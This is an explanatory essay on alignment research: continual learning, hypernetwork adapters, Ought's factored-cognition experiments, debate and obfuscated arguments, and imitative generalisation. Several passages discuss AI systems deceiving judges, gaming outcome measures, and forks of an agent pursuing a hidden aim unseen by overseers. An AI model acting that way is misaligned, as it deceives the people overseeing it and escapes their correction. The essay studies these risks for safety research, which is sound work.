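Developers could also keep updating the weights instead of freezing them. Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Byrnes that context alone is not enough. But he says this view has made his predictions worse overall, and he now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), or distilling a model's own reasoning into its weights, will be enough. Byrnes agrees that such a system would be a real continual learner, but the improvement would then come from the program that updates the weights rather than from imitating a teacher. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and absorb them in this way.

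One established method is context distillation, a form of self-distillation in which a single model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a document c and a question x, and the student sees only the question. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ_c, to minimise

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

where p is the probability that each version gives to an answer y. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. Suppose a document says that a meeting is in room 42. With the document, the model gives "42" a probability of 0.9, and without it, 0.01. If all other answers count as one, the divergence is 3.82. Once training has raised the student's probability to 0.8, the divergence is 0.04 and the student mostly knows the room without reading the document.

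Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, measured how well this works and proposed a faster alternative. They train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document once and produce the weight changes directly. The changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

W′ = W + αBA

Changing every entry of a matrix W with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns would take 4 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, the size used for each stretch of text, needs only 32,000.

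On 100 items from a reading test, they compared each method with the original model when it had the passage in front of it:

| Method | Share of the full-context score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation, 20 generated questions | 51% | 129 seconds |
| Context distillation, 100 generated questions | 65% | 631 seconds |
| Context distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 9 seconds |
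| Doc-to-LoRA | 87% | 0.09 seconds |

Ordinary context distillation works very well when the model is trained on the same question it will later be asked, but much less well when another model has to predict users' questions. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation with hundreds or thousands of generated questions would probably outperform Doc-to-LoRA, but take far longer. On longer documents, Doc-to-LoRA scored 86 per cent in a fifth of a second, while distillation with 25 questions scored 75 per cent in nearly eight minutes. Doc-to-LoRA also recovered a four-digit number hidden in about 40,000 tokens of text almost every time, although the underlying model's context window is only about 8,000 tokens. *SHINE* describes another hypernetwork that turns a text into an adapter in a single pass.

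These results are some evidence against Byrnes's claim, because the hypernetwork has learned to predict roughly where a learning process would end without running it. But the process is short, and the model already has the concepts it needs to understand the documents. The tests check only whether the model can use what one document says, not whether it can master a new subject or build on what it learned earlier. One commenter suggested training a hypernetwork on the histories of 10,000 deep Q-networks and then applying its updates repeatedly, which would test Byrnes's claim much more directly.

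Another of their experiments is relevant to tacit knowledge. The hypernetwork converted activations from a model that takes images as input into weight changes for a text-only model. The text-only model then picked the right label out of ten for 75 per cent of the images, although neither it nor the hypernetwork had been trained on images. Knowledge can therefore pass between networks without anyone putting it into words, at least when it is as simple as whether a picture shows a church or a golf ball.

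Models in ordinary use still learn mostly through text. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, a language model doesn't remember an earlier conversation unless it wrote notes, and most chat platforms now keep some notes about their users. Coding agents also read instruction files that they or their users have saved. Updating weights during use is less common, but Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has trained its Composer model on data from users' sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. Composer is closer to a lifelong learner than the frozen student in Byrnes's argument, although it learns in batches from many people at once.

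Developers are cautious partly because new training can damage old skills. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this problem has shrunk, because large pretrained models forget much less than the small ones studied earlier. It identifies cumulative learning as the greater weakness. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and language models don't get as much help from what they already know. Notes, retrieval of past documents and distillation might together fix this, but the essay also considers it possible that AI systems need something closer to the brain, which has no sharp boundary between short-term and long-term learning.

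### A new construction in mathematics

As further support, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had achieved impressive results in mathematics without coming up with useful new conceptual frames. This fitted his theory that models are good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones.

Seven months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as solving any problem in NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing a message that lets someone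 check whether it was written properly by testing a few symbols. Moshkovitz said that this one was neither the long code nor the short code, the two she would have expected, and that it involved a strange recursive construction.

Byrnes can therefore no longer point to a lack of new concepts as he did in March. A model built a mathematical object that an expert in the field didn't recognise, and a certificate from the proof checker Lean confirms the proof. The same release also included a faster way to multiply matrices, which Aaronson says takes a completely different approach from earlier methods.

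The proof provides much less evidence about learning over a lifetime. Moshkovitz compared the new code with codes that researchers already knew, so the model had a developed field to draw on. The field was also active. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread. The model in the linear algebra experiment would have no such field to draw on. Also, a code invented for one proof only has to stay usable until the proof is finished, whereas Byrnes is concerned with concepts that support further concepts for years. A more informative test would be whether a model with frozen weights could read the paper and use the new code fluently on other problems. People hadn't managed that yet either. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood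 almost none of the proofs.

Mathematical proofs can also be checked automatically, an advantage that most fields lack. When a commenter cited an earlier AI system as evidence that models can improve by themselves, Byrnes replied that the system had used Lean, a proof checker, to find out which of its proofs were valid, and that people did mathematics long before such tools existed. Even if language models invent concepts freely, it doesn't follow that a frozen student could continue its teacher's learning.

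### Adversarially robust augmentation and distillation

One alignment proposal, adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, depends directly on that claim. Wyeth developed it with Abram Demski. It begins with a person, or possibly a committee, whose values the developers endorse. The developers train an AI advisor slightly smarter than the person. The two work together under strict rules about what advice the person may use, and a student learns to imitate the pair. The student then takes the person's place, with a smarter advisor, and the process repeats.

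The method closely resembles iterated amplification, but the extra ability comes from an untrusted advisor rather than from copies of the current model. The rules therefore have to protect the person from advice that is true but selective.

Wyeth illustrates this with a choice between a certain $6 and a gamble. The gamble draws one of ten numbers at random and pays $10 or nothing, depending on a digit associated with that number. The person can't work out the digits and gives each number an even chance of paying, so the gamble looks worth $5. The advisor then proves that seven of the numbers pay, so the gamble is worth at least $7 and the person should take it.

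Suppose instead that the advisor proves this for only five numbers. If the other five still had an even chance of paying, the gamble would be worth $7.50. But the advisor may have checked them all and kept quiet about the ones that don't pay. In that case the gamble is worth only $5, and a cautious person would refuse it. If the person knows that the other five are too hard even for the advisor to work out, they can infer nothing from its silence, and the gamble is worth $7.50. The advisor should therefore be only slightly smarter, so that the person can rely on some limit to what it knows.

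Wyeth relies on an argument by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter that imitation learning is probably existentially safe. Byrnes objected that the student would lose the ability to keep learning over weeks and months, so the first round of distillation would make it much less capable. Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. He agreed that the chess experiment would fail with current methods but thought it could work with future ones, if the student had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

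Byrnes then asked which objective would update the student's weights. If developers first train the student to imitate a person and then add another kind of learning, the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to the resulting agent. His example was an agent that learns Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind to them.

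Wyeth answered that imitation would remain the only outer objective. The student would learn to match a person's behaviour over long periods, including how the person learns, and would update itself while running by a rule it had acquired through this imitation. Byrnes restated this as a search through a family of learning algorithms for the one that best matches Joe. He accepted that this could work in principle, but asked why anyone would then need advisors, since developers could run a million copies of the imitated Joe at a hundred times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that an imitation might not stay faithful over a thousand years of thinking, that this route could be less capable than the alternatives, and that developers will eventually need a way to go beyond human ability.

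Wyeth's first point is also a problem for his own proposal. A record of how Joe changed over a year can show whether an imitation changes in the same way over that year, but not what either would become after ten, and two learning rules that agree at first may lead to quite different values later. Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25 per cent even if developers did everything right. He has since come to doubt that the plan would work at all, because an advisor based on a language model may have done a vast amount of computation during pretraining, which makes it hard to set a limit on what it knows.

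A brain-like agent could itself be the student in amplification. It could study answers that a person and several assistants had worked out together, and it would keep learning afterwards, so Byrnes's objection to frozen students would not apply. His Pac-Man objection would still apply, because the agent's reward function would determine what it came to want, and the agent could know what a careful person would answer without wanting to act on it.

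## Ought's experiments: splitting a problem among people who share no memory

In amplification, a student learns from a group's answers, which is useful only if the group can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Amplification therefore relies on factored cognition, which means splitting a problem into small, mostly independent tasks for workers who share no memory. If nobody can split a problem this way, the group's answer is no better than the model's own, and distillation adds nothing.

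Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 using a program to split the questions. The non-profit research group Ought wanted to know whether people could split questions themselves, and ran experiments with human participants until the end of 2019.

### Isolated workspaces

In talks in 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller explained how Ought planned to divide the work. Every question gets a workspace and one worker, who can reply, make notes or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different person in a new workspace. A worker might have 15 minutes and would see only their own question and the replies to their subquestions. To multiply 36 by 24, for instance, one worker could ask for 36 × 20 and 36 × 4, receive 720 and 144, and reply 864. The people who did the smaller multiplications would not need to know what the results were for.

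The isolation is meant to keep hidden state from building up. The record includes everything in a workspace when its worker acted, so a model can learn to imitate each step. A bad result could come only from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

Such a tree can run any algorithm, but people might not be able to come up with the right one through short tasks. Stuhlmüller expected particular trouble with a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who got that far would have solved many easier problems and built up concepts and rules of thumb. People with 15 minutes each would have to replace all of this with explicit written steps, and he wasn't sure how they could. Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra raises much the same difficulty, with forward passes in place of people.

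### Reading tests and a programming relay

Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes two early tests. In the first, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In all but one session, they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

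One person needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought it had probably not yet reached the hard core of factored cognition. It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and began to favour limiting how much each worker could read and write.

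In the second test, a relay, each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone new. One of the simpler puzzles was to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A participant working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical puzzle. According to Ought, 98 people signed up and solved four of 40 puzzles in 281 attempts, which took about 47 hours in total.

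This low success rate is weaker evidence against splitting up the work than it may seem, because 47 hours spread over 40 puzzles is only about 70 minutes each. Many puzzles would have gone unfinished even if the participants had worked at full speed. Some participants also couldn't have solved the puzzles alone.

In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and a mistake in one line of code remained at the end because it was hard to find in a ten-minute turn. One participant later recalled ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. People made progress more easily when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

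### Splitting up the judging

In March 2019, Ought switched from having participants split up the work of producing an answer to having them split up the work of judging one. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it, and people can judge an expert's answer without knowing how the expert found it. A judgement between two answers can also be used to reward a learning system, whereas a demonstration only shows what a good answer looks like.

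The new test combined amplification with debate. Two experts read a Pitchfork album review, and each gave an answer about what the reviewer thought. One expert was honest and the other tried to deceive the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge had to choose between the answers after reading at most 650 characters and asking up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge chose between those two answers in the same way.

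More than 60 people together spent over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought could not show that judges reliably picked the honest answer. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months, and the question at the top of the tree still had no answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore just one branch, as in a debate.

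### Film reviews, one step at a time

The last experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), produced the clearest numbers. It used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold.

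At least four people judged each step. Suppose their estimates were 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and the threshold was 50 per cent. The 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, so the step fails. One failed step was enough to reject the whole argument.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
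| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. The 69 per cent is also close to a best case, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59 and 55 per cent on the same arguments. Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims had helped. This is a serious gap because amplification depends on deeper trees giving better answers.

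Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and such disagreement would do more damage in larger trees. If a sound step passes 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an argument with four such steps, about the average for the deeper trees, passes 52 per cent of the time. One with twenty passes 4 per cent of the time.

More judges per step could reduce this noise, but some errors had another cause. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. In another review, a long description of a character's bad day conveys that the film is good, although no single sentence is much evidence of its quality.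 Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better. A larger tree could include more of the description, but someone would still have to notice what the pieces imply together.

### Ought's case for readable steps

Ought then turned to building Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and became a research assistant based on language models. A reader commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a forum post about the film-review results, called the experiments not very conclusive and asked what the lack of further updates implied about factored cognition. The published results don't refute factored cognition, because Ought was still learning how to run the experiments and a person could do most of the tasks alone in an hour or two.

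Ought continued to split up work but began giving the pieces to language models. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022, argues that developers should build systems from steps people can understand, and should judge each step by whether it makes sense. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could search for studies, discard those without randomised trials or with a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. People can check this procedure without waiting years to see how the advice turns out. A system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure its developers use.

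Later that year, Ought gave an example of how small the steps could be. To find out whether a study was double-blind, one model might only have to check whether a paragraph states that there was a placebo. Developers would not train the parts jointly on the final result, because joint training tends to erase each part's separate meaning.

Ought acknowledged that the history of machine learning gave reason to doubt this approach, since systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones in vision and language. The approach's safety argument also assumes that each part is limited, because a small model with little memory has less room for extensive hidden knowledge. A lifelong learner instead stores years of experience in weights that nobody can read. People could still train it on their approval of its individual steps, but only where they understood those steps.

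### The worker who leaves the meeting

Byrnes made a more basic objection in a comment on an essay by Rafael Harth, who wrote a series about factored cognition. Byrnes thinks of a person's understanding as a huge number of small routines running in parallel, most of which do nothing until a particular cue appears. For example, an arrangement of chess pieces might make a player think of moving a pawn. She then imagines the board after that move, and the new position triggers other routines.

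His main example is the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac. This isn't quite true, but programmers can rely on it because they also know the exceptions. They don't need to list the exceptions in advance, because they remember the relevant one when they see a file path in shared code, user interface code, or a call to a system library.

Byrnes compares this to a team meeting. Someone sits quietly until a colleague proposes an idea, then immediately says that she tried it last week and it didn't work. In factored cognition, she would have presented a report and left before the colleague spoke. She could have included the warning only if she had known someone would propose the idea. For this reason Byrnes is "cautiously pessimistic" about factored cognition, though he accepts that it might work.

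The claim about high-school activists shows the same problem on a small scale. A judge who had read the whole review would probably have thought of the college graduate when they saw the word "kids".

Harth had reached similar conclusions by a different route. He replied that the problem was real but might be solvable. In a later essay, he argued that ordinary thinking also breaks questions into parts. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head may work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34 to get 204. Someone choosing a present may ask what the friend enjoys or has complained about lately. If people solve hard problems this way, splitting problems up can't by itself make factored cognition fail.

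The important difference, for Harth, is how often a thinker can alternate between asking and answering. Each answer suggests a better next question. A person who thinks about a problem for decades can go back and forth millions of times, while a worker with an hour cannot. He sketches this with a simple model in which every answer increases the thinker's understanding by a fixed fraction c:

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ

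Here f(t) is the thinker's understanding after t questions, starting from 1. If c is 0.05, twenty questions raise it to 2.7, and two hundred raise it to about 17,000. Extra workers can answer harder subquestions, but they don't give the person at the top more time to learn which ones to ask. Harth points out that real progress is much less regular. He also thinks debate may avoid this limit, because debaters who already understand a problem can choose the useful subquestions for the judge.

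### Building blocks that take years to form

Harth also worries about intuition. He describes a person's abilities as a library of building blocks, each of which produces a result in what feels like a single step. Most people have one for working out where a ball will land, and a strong chess player has one for judging certain positions. People are aware of the result but not the calculation behind it. Harth argues that all thinking works like this, and that people call it intuition when they can't explain the result afterwards.

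Workers can't divide one of these building blocks among themselves, so factored cognition is limited to the ones they already have, unless they can form new ones. People usually form new ones by seeing many examples, sometimes over thousands of hours of practice. An expert worker starts with a good set, but Harth doubts that it could grow much during short tasks. These building blocks are also tacit knowledge, which causes separate difficulties when an expert has to persuade a judge.

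### When every worker is a fork

In Ought's experiments, the workers were different people who knew little about the problem. With a lifelong learner, the workers could all be forks of one agent that had worked in the field for years. Nobody has tried this, so we can only infer its effects.

Suppose an agent has written software for ten years, and its developers make 100 forks to write the parts of a new program. Every fork starts with the agent's whole library of building blocks, which answers Harth's worry for any skill the agent already has. It also removes part of Byrnes's objection, because each fork knows all the exceptions to the Python rule and will think of them when it meets the right cue. Similarly, if the agent had studied the first half of a mathematics textbook, every fork could begin at the middle.

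But the cues can still end up in different workspaces. Suppose one fork writes a function that saves a file, and assumes the program will run on a Mac. Another fork decides that the program should run on Windows too. Both know that file paths differ between the two systems, but neither sees both the Windows requirement and the file path. A single agent doing both jobs would probably have noticed the problem. More experience before the split would not prevent the mistake, since both forks already have the knowledge they need.

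Developers could let the forks read and comment on one another's work. Harth considers a version of HCH in which workers can ask the same colleague follow-up questions. He thinks this would help with missing context but not with the other problems he describes. If the forks kept running and learning for months, they would be a team of long-lived agents, and the method would no longer be factored cognition.

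The forks would also have to learn anything the original agent didn't know. If the new program depends on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, one fork could spend months studying it, but what it learned would be only in its own weights. It could write a report for the others or, perhaps, share the changes to its weights. Doc-to-LoRA shows that weight changes can store a document's contents, but combining months of separate learning is much harder.

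Forks of one agent would be less useful than different people for catching mistakes. Ought found that it had to give the same task to several people and combine their answers. If five judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time. Five forks may all misread a question in the same way, and a vote among them would not correct the mistake.

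The most serious drawback is the risk to safety. Ought kept its workspaces short and separate so that no hidden state could build up between them, but each fork would start with the hidden state that the agent had built up over its lifetime. Ought's participants also had experience that nobody could read, but they were separate people with ordinary human motives. An overseer could read every question and reply that passed between the forks without learning why they answered as they did. If the original agent had acquired an aim that its developers would reject, all 100 forks would have it too, and they could act on it in their separate workspaces without communicating.

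## Chess masters and other experts: arguing from knowledge that cannot be put into words

Forks of one agent can share its experience without describing it, but a judge learns only what the debaters say. Debate can therefore use an agent's tacit knowledge only if the agent can turn it into arguments.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't explain how. Polanyi added that people can convey some of this knowledge if they have the right means. When police gave witnesses a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, the witnesses could put together a face that they could not have described.

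### What surgeons leave out

Studies of surgeons give some idea of how much experts omit. In 2010 Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps:

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share left out |
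|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to perform an action for only 13 per cent of the actions on the list.

The researchers compiled the list through cognitive task analysis, a method in which an interviewer takes experts through a task step by step and asks what they notice and how they decide. They interviewed the three teachers in the same way. On average, the teachers had covered 44 per cent of the steps before the detailed questions began and 66 per cent by the time they had answered them. In a 2012 study by Richard Clark and colleagues, surgeons who described from memory how to insert an emergency shunt into the femoral artery left out nearly 70 per cent of the decisions.

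The samples are very small, and the list of 46 steps can't include anything that no surgeon managed to say. But the teachers could put much of what they had left out into words when asked good questions, which brought out another fifth of the procedure. This is encouraging for debate, because an opponent's objections can work like an interviewer's questions. Other surgeons supplied the steps that a teacher still missed, but forks of a single agent would tend to leave out the same things.

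### Grading Magnus Carlsen's thoughts

Byrnes considers training a brain-like agent by having people grade its thoughts. The thoughts would come too fast for the graders to keep up, and the graders would not understand them. He compares the task to judging how Magnus Carlsen is doing during a chess game from a database dump of the connections in his brain. The agent's thoughts could be even harder to grade, because they would include concepts it had invented.

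A commenter replied that no part of Carlsen's brain has to do this either. On Byrnes's own account, the circuits that supply Carlsen's rewards contain no knowledge of chess. Other parts of the brain, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, learn to translate Carlsen's thoughts into predictions those circuits can use. Developers could likewise train an agent's thought assessors to predict things people understand, such as the future climate. The judge would then assess the predictions without having to read the world model. Byrnes agreed and revised the passage.

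The reply makes the judge's task much easier but limits what the judge can find out. Suppose an agent that manages a reservoir wants to release less water in spring, and its thought assessor predicts a 2 per cent chance of a flood within a year. The judge understands the prediction but not the reasons for it. If the agent makes hundreds of such predictions, people can compare them with what happens. They can't do this for a disaster the agent has never experienced, or for a plan it could carry out only once. The commenter also conceded that it might be too hard to list everything people need and want.

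A second agent could challenge the 2 per cent figure in a debate. But if both agents rely on a feel for the river acquired over many years, the judge again depends on what they can put into words.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano distinguish two broad ways of knowing something: reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, but they had hoped it could also cover much of what a model learns from data, because there might be a long argument for the same conclusion in which a person could follow each step.

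That hope now looks doubtful for some kinds of expertise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. The paper accepts that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. Its example is research taste, a scientist's sense of which projects are worth pursuing. It adds that turning such knowledge into deductive arguments might require very large argument trees. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about computations, which may be far too long to write out in a form that a person can judge, even when an AI can judge a short version.

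Suppose two debaters are arguing about a chess position, and one claims that a bishop sacrifice wins by force. The other, a chess master, is sure it fails because she has seen hundreds of similar attacks fail. The judge knows only the rules. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, the next six moves can go about 700 million ways. If the master can name the defence that works, she wins the debate quickly, because the judge can see the attack fail. But if she knows only from experience that there must be a defence, she has to guess what it is, and her opponent can defeat most of her guesses.

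Barnes and Christiano call the opponent's case an obfuscated argument, because both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano found that such arguments are easy to make when they had people debate physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a train on a circular track. They chose judges who answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics question, so the judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer already.

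The team found remedies for several other dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and settle on a convenient meaning later. To prevent this, the rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate had to stand in. The rule would suit a lifelong learner better, because developers could save a copy of the agent at each statement. But the copy couldn't point to a flaw that the agent itself couldn't find.

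A debater can defend a false claim, F, with an obfuscated argument. He picks a related statement, A, that is hard to settle and about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if it isn't. Nobody can tell which one to attack without settling A. He can then defend each assertion in the same way, and so on. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

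An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, honest arguments had around 30 steps with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. The post's sample arguments show that people can build convincing obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't report how often these would win.

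A commenter on the post imagines a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that her opponent's approach makes things messy. That feeling is useful evidence to her, but she can't easily justify it to a judge who hasn't solved those problems. The commenter concludes that debate probably works badly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

Barnes and Christiano therefore doubt that debate can answer questions as hard as the PSPACE result suggested. They think that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it.

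### Searching for notes that people can use

Imitative generalisation is meant to draw out learned knowledge without an argument. Christiano proposed it as "learning the prior". A prior is what someone considers plausible before seeing the data. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thought neural networks start with a prior that doesn't match people's beliefs. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) describes how a person's prior could guide the learning instead.

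Her example is a collection of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network may learn that a white lower half means "husky", and then fail on huskies standing on grass. Imitative generalisation instead searches for written notes, z, that would help a person label the photographs. It chooses the notes that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes z. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person assigns to the correct label y for photograph x after reading the notes. The sum covers all the labelled photographs.

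Suppose people give the note "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a prior probability of 1 in 100, and the note "a husky is a dog in a picture with a white lower half" a prior probability of 1 in a million. Using the first note, they assign the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each photograph, because some breeds are hard to tell apart. Using the second, they assign it 0.99.

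| | Wolf note | Snow note |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the prior | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Fit to 100 photographs | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | −9.7 | −14.8 |
| Fit to 1,000 photographs | −51.3 | −10.1 |
| Total | −55.9 | −23.9 |

With 100 photographs, the wolf note wins because people find it much more plausible. In Barnes's example both notes fit the photographs equally well, so the prior would always determine the winner. But if the more plausible note fits slightly worse, enough data will outweigh the prior, and with 1,000 photographs the snow note wins. A more detailed description of a husky could reverse this result, but it would need to contain the details that experts find hard to put into words.

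People can't score every possible set of notes, so models learn to imitate their judgements. One model predicts how plausible people would find a set of notes, and another predicts how people would label a photograph after reading them. As the search produces new notes, people judge some of them, and both models train on the new answers. Once the search has found the best notes, people use them to label some of the new photographs, including huskies on grass. A final model learns to label the rest as people would.

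Barnes sees the form of the notes as a central difficulty. Explaining how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and writing down everything a vision model has learned would take an extremely long text. Diagrams would help with dogs, but it is less clear what would help a person understand instructions about protein folding.

The notes could instead be a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person could then use the network's ear detector without knowing how it works, much as a blind person could use it to label photographs. People would still judge whether the labels made sense. If a supposed husky detector responded only to snow, not to ears, tail or coat, they could reject its label as implausible.

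This remedy comes closest of all to the knowledge in an agent's world model, because it lets people use a skill they can't describe. It would be hard to apply to a lifelong learner, though, because the learner's world model would have too many parts to label and would keep changing. Developers could label a frozen fork, but the labels would describe the agent as it was when they made the fork.

They could also ignore the agent's world model and search for notes that explain a recording of its experiences. They would need a suitable recording, and the search would have to rediscover what the agent took years to learn. Even then, the notes would describe the world based on the recorded data, not what the agent believes. Someone who wanted to know why the agent had predicted a 2 per cent chance of a flood might get a good independent forecast but not the agent's reasons.

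### Putting probabilities on the pieces

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate structure but no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover Alice, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, the judge checks a claim directly.

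Alice earns reward when Bob's estimates turn out to be wrong in the direction she named. Suppose she claims that a new program works, and Bob gives this a 30 per cent chance. She says his estimate is too low and offers nine tests. They agree that the program works if most of the tests pass. If Bob thinks each test is 90 per cent likely to pass, these estimates imply that the program almost certainly works, and Alice earns about 0.7, the difference between this near-certainty and his original 30 per cent.

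Bob could avoid this by rating each test at 40 per cent. If the tests are independent, that implies a 27 per cent chance that most will pass, which is close to his first estimate. Alice loses 0.03. She then picks a test and says that 40 per cent is too low. The judge runs the test and it passes. Alice earns 0.6, multiplied by a factor that gives later rounds more weight, so Bob has only delayed his loss.

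Now suppose Alice is lying. She claims that a huge number is prime, although both debaters know that it comes from an encryption system that multiplies two secret primes. Neither can find the factors. In the dispute over the primes below 16, Bob could always point to the half that contained the mistake. This time, Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains one, and Bob doesn't know which range to attack. He can say that each range is 90 per cent likely to be free of factors, and that exactly one of the ten is not. If Alice picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

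0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Her lie earns her nothing on average, although Bob never finds the factor.

This protection comes at a price, because an honest Alice may also have an argument that depends on every subclaim. Bob can then lower each estimate slightly and imply that her conclusion is probably false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

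P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a number fixed in advance. The smaller ρ is, the more robust the argument must be.

Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. Someone would have to overturn 17 of those 66 studies, or about a quarter, to change the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. If the conclusion instead depends on all 99 studies being sound, one bad study is enough to change it, and ρ is 99. The paper's original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

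Alice gets little reward for an argument that isn't stable, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. If a chess master knows that a sacrifice fails but has no robust argument for it, the protocol would stop her opponent from winning with an obfuscated argument, but it wouldn't reward her for being right. An agent trained this way might learn to choose plans it can defend over better plans it can't.

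The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. She doesn't have to explain how she knows the answers, so she can rely on intuition for many of them as long as each path ends in something the judge can check.

A lifelong learner might use its history as a stable argument. The chess master could say that she has seen 99 similar sacrifices and that 66 failed, and the judge could pick one of those games and look it up. An agent whose developers had recorded its experiences could do the same with thousands of cases. But the debaters could still disagree about which cases are similar, and recognising relevant similarities is a large part of expertise.

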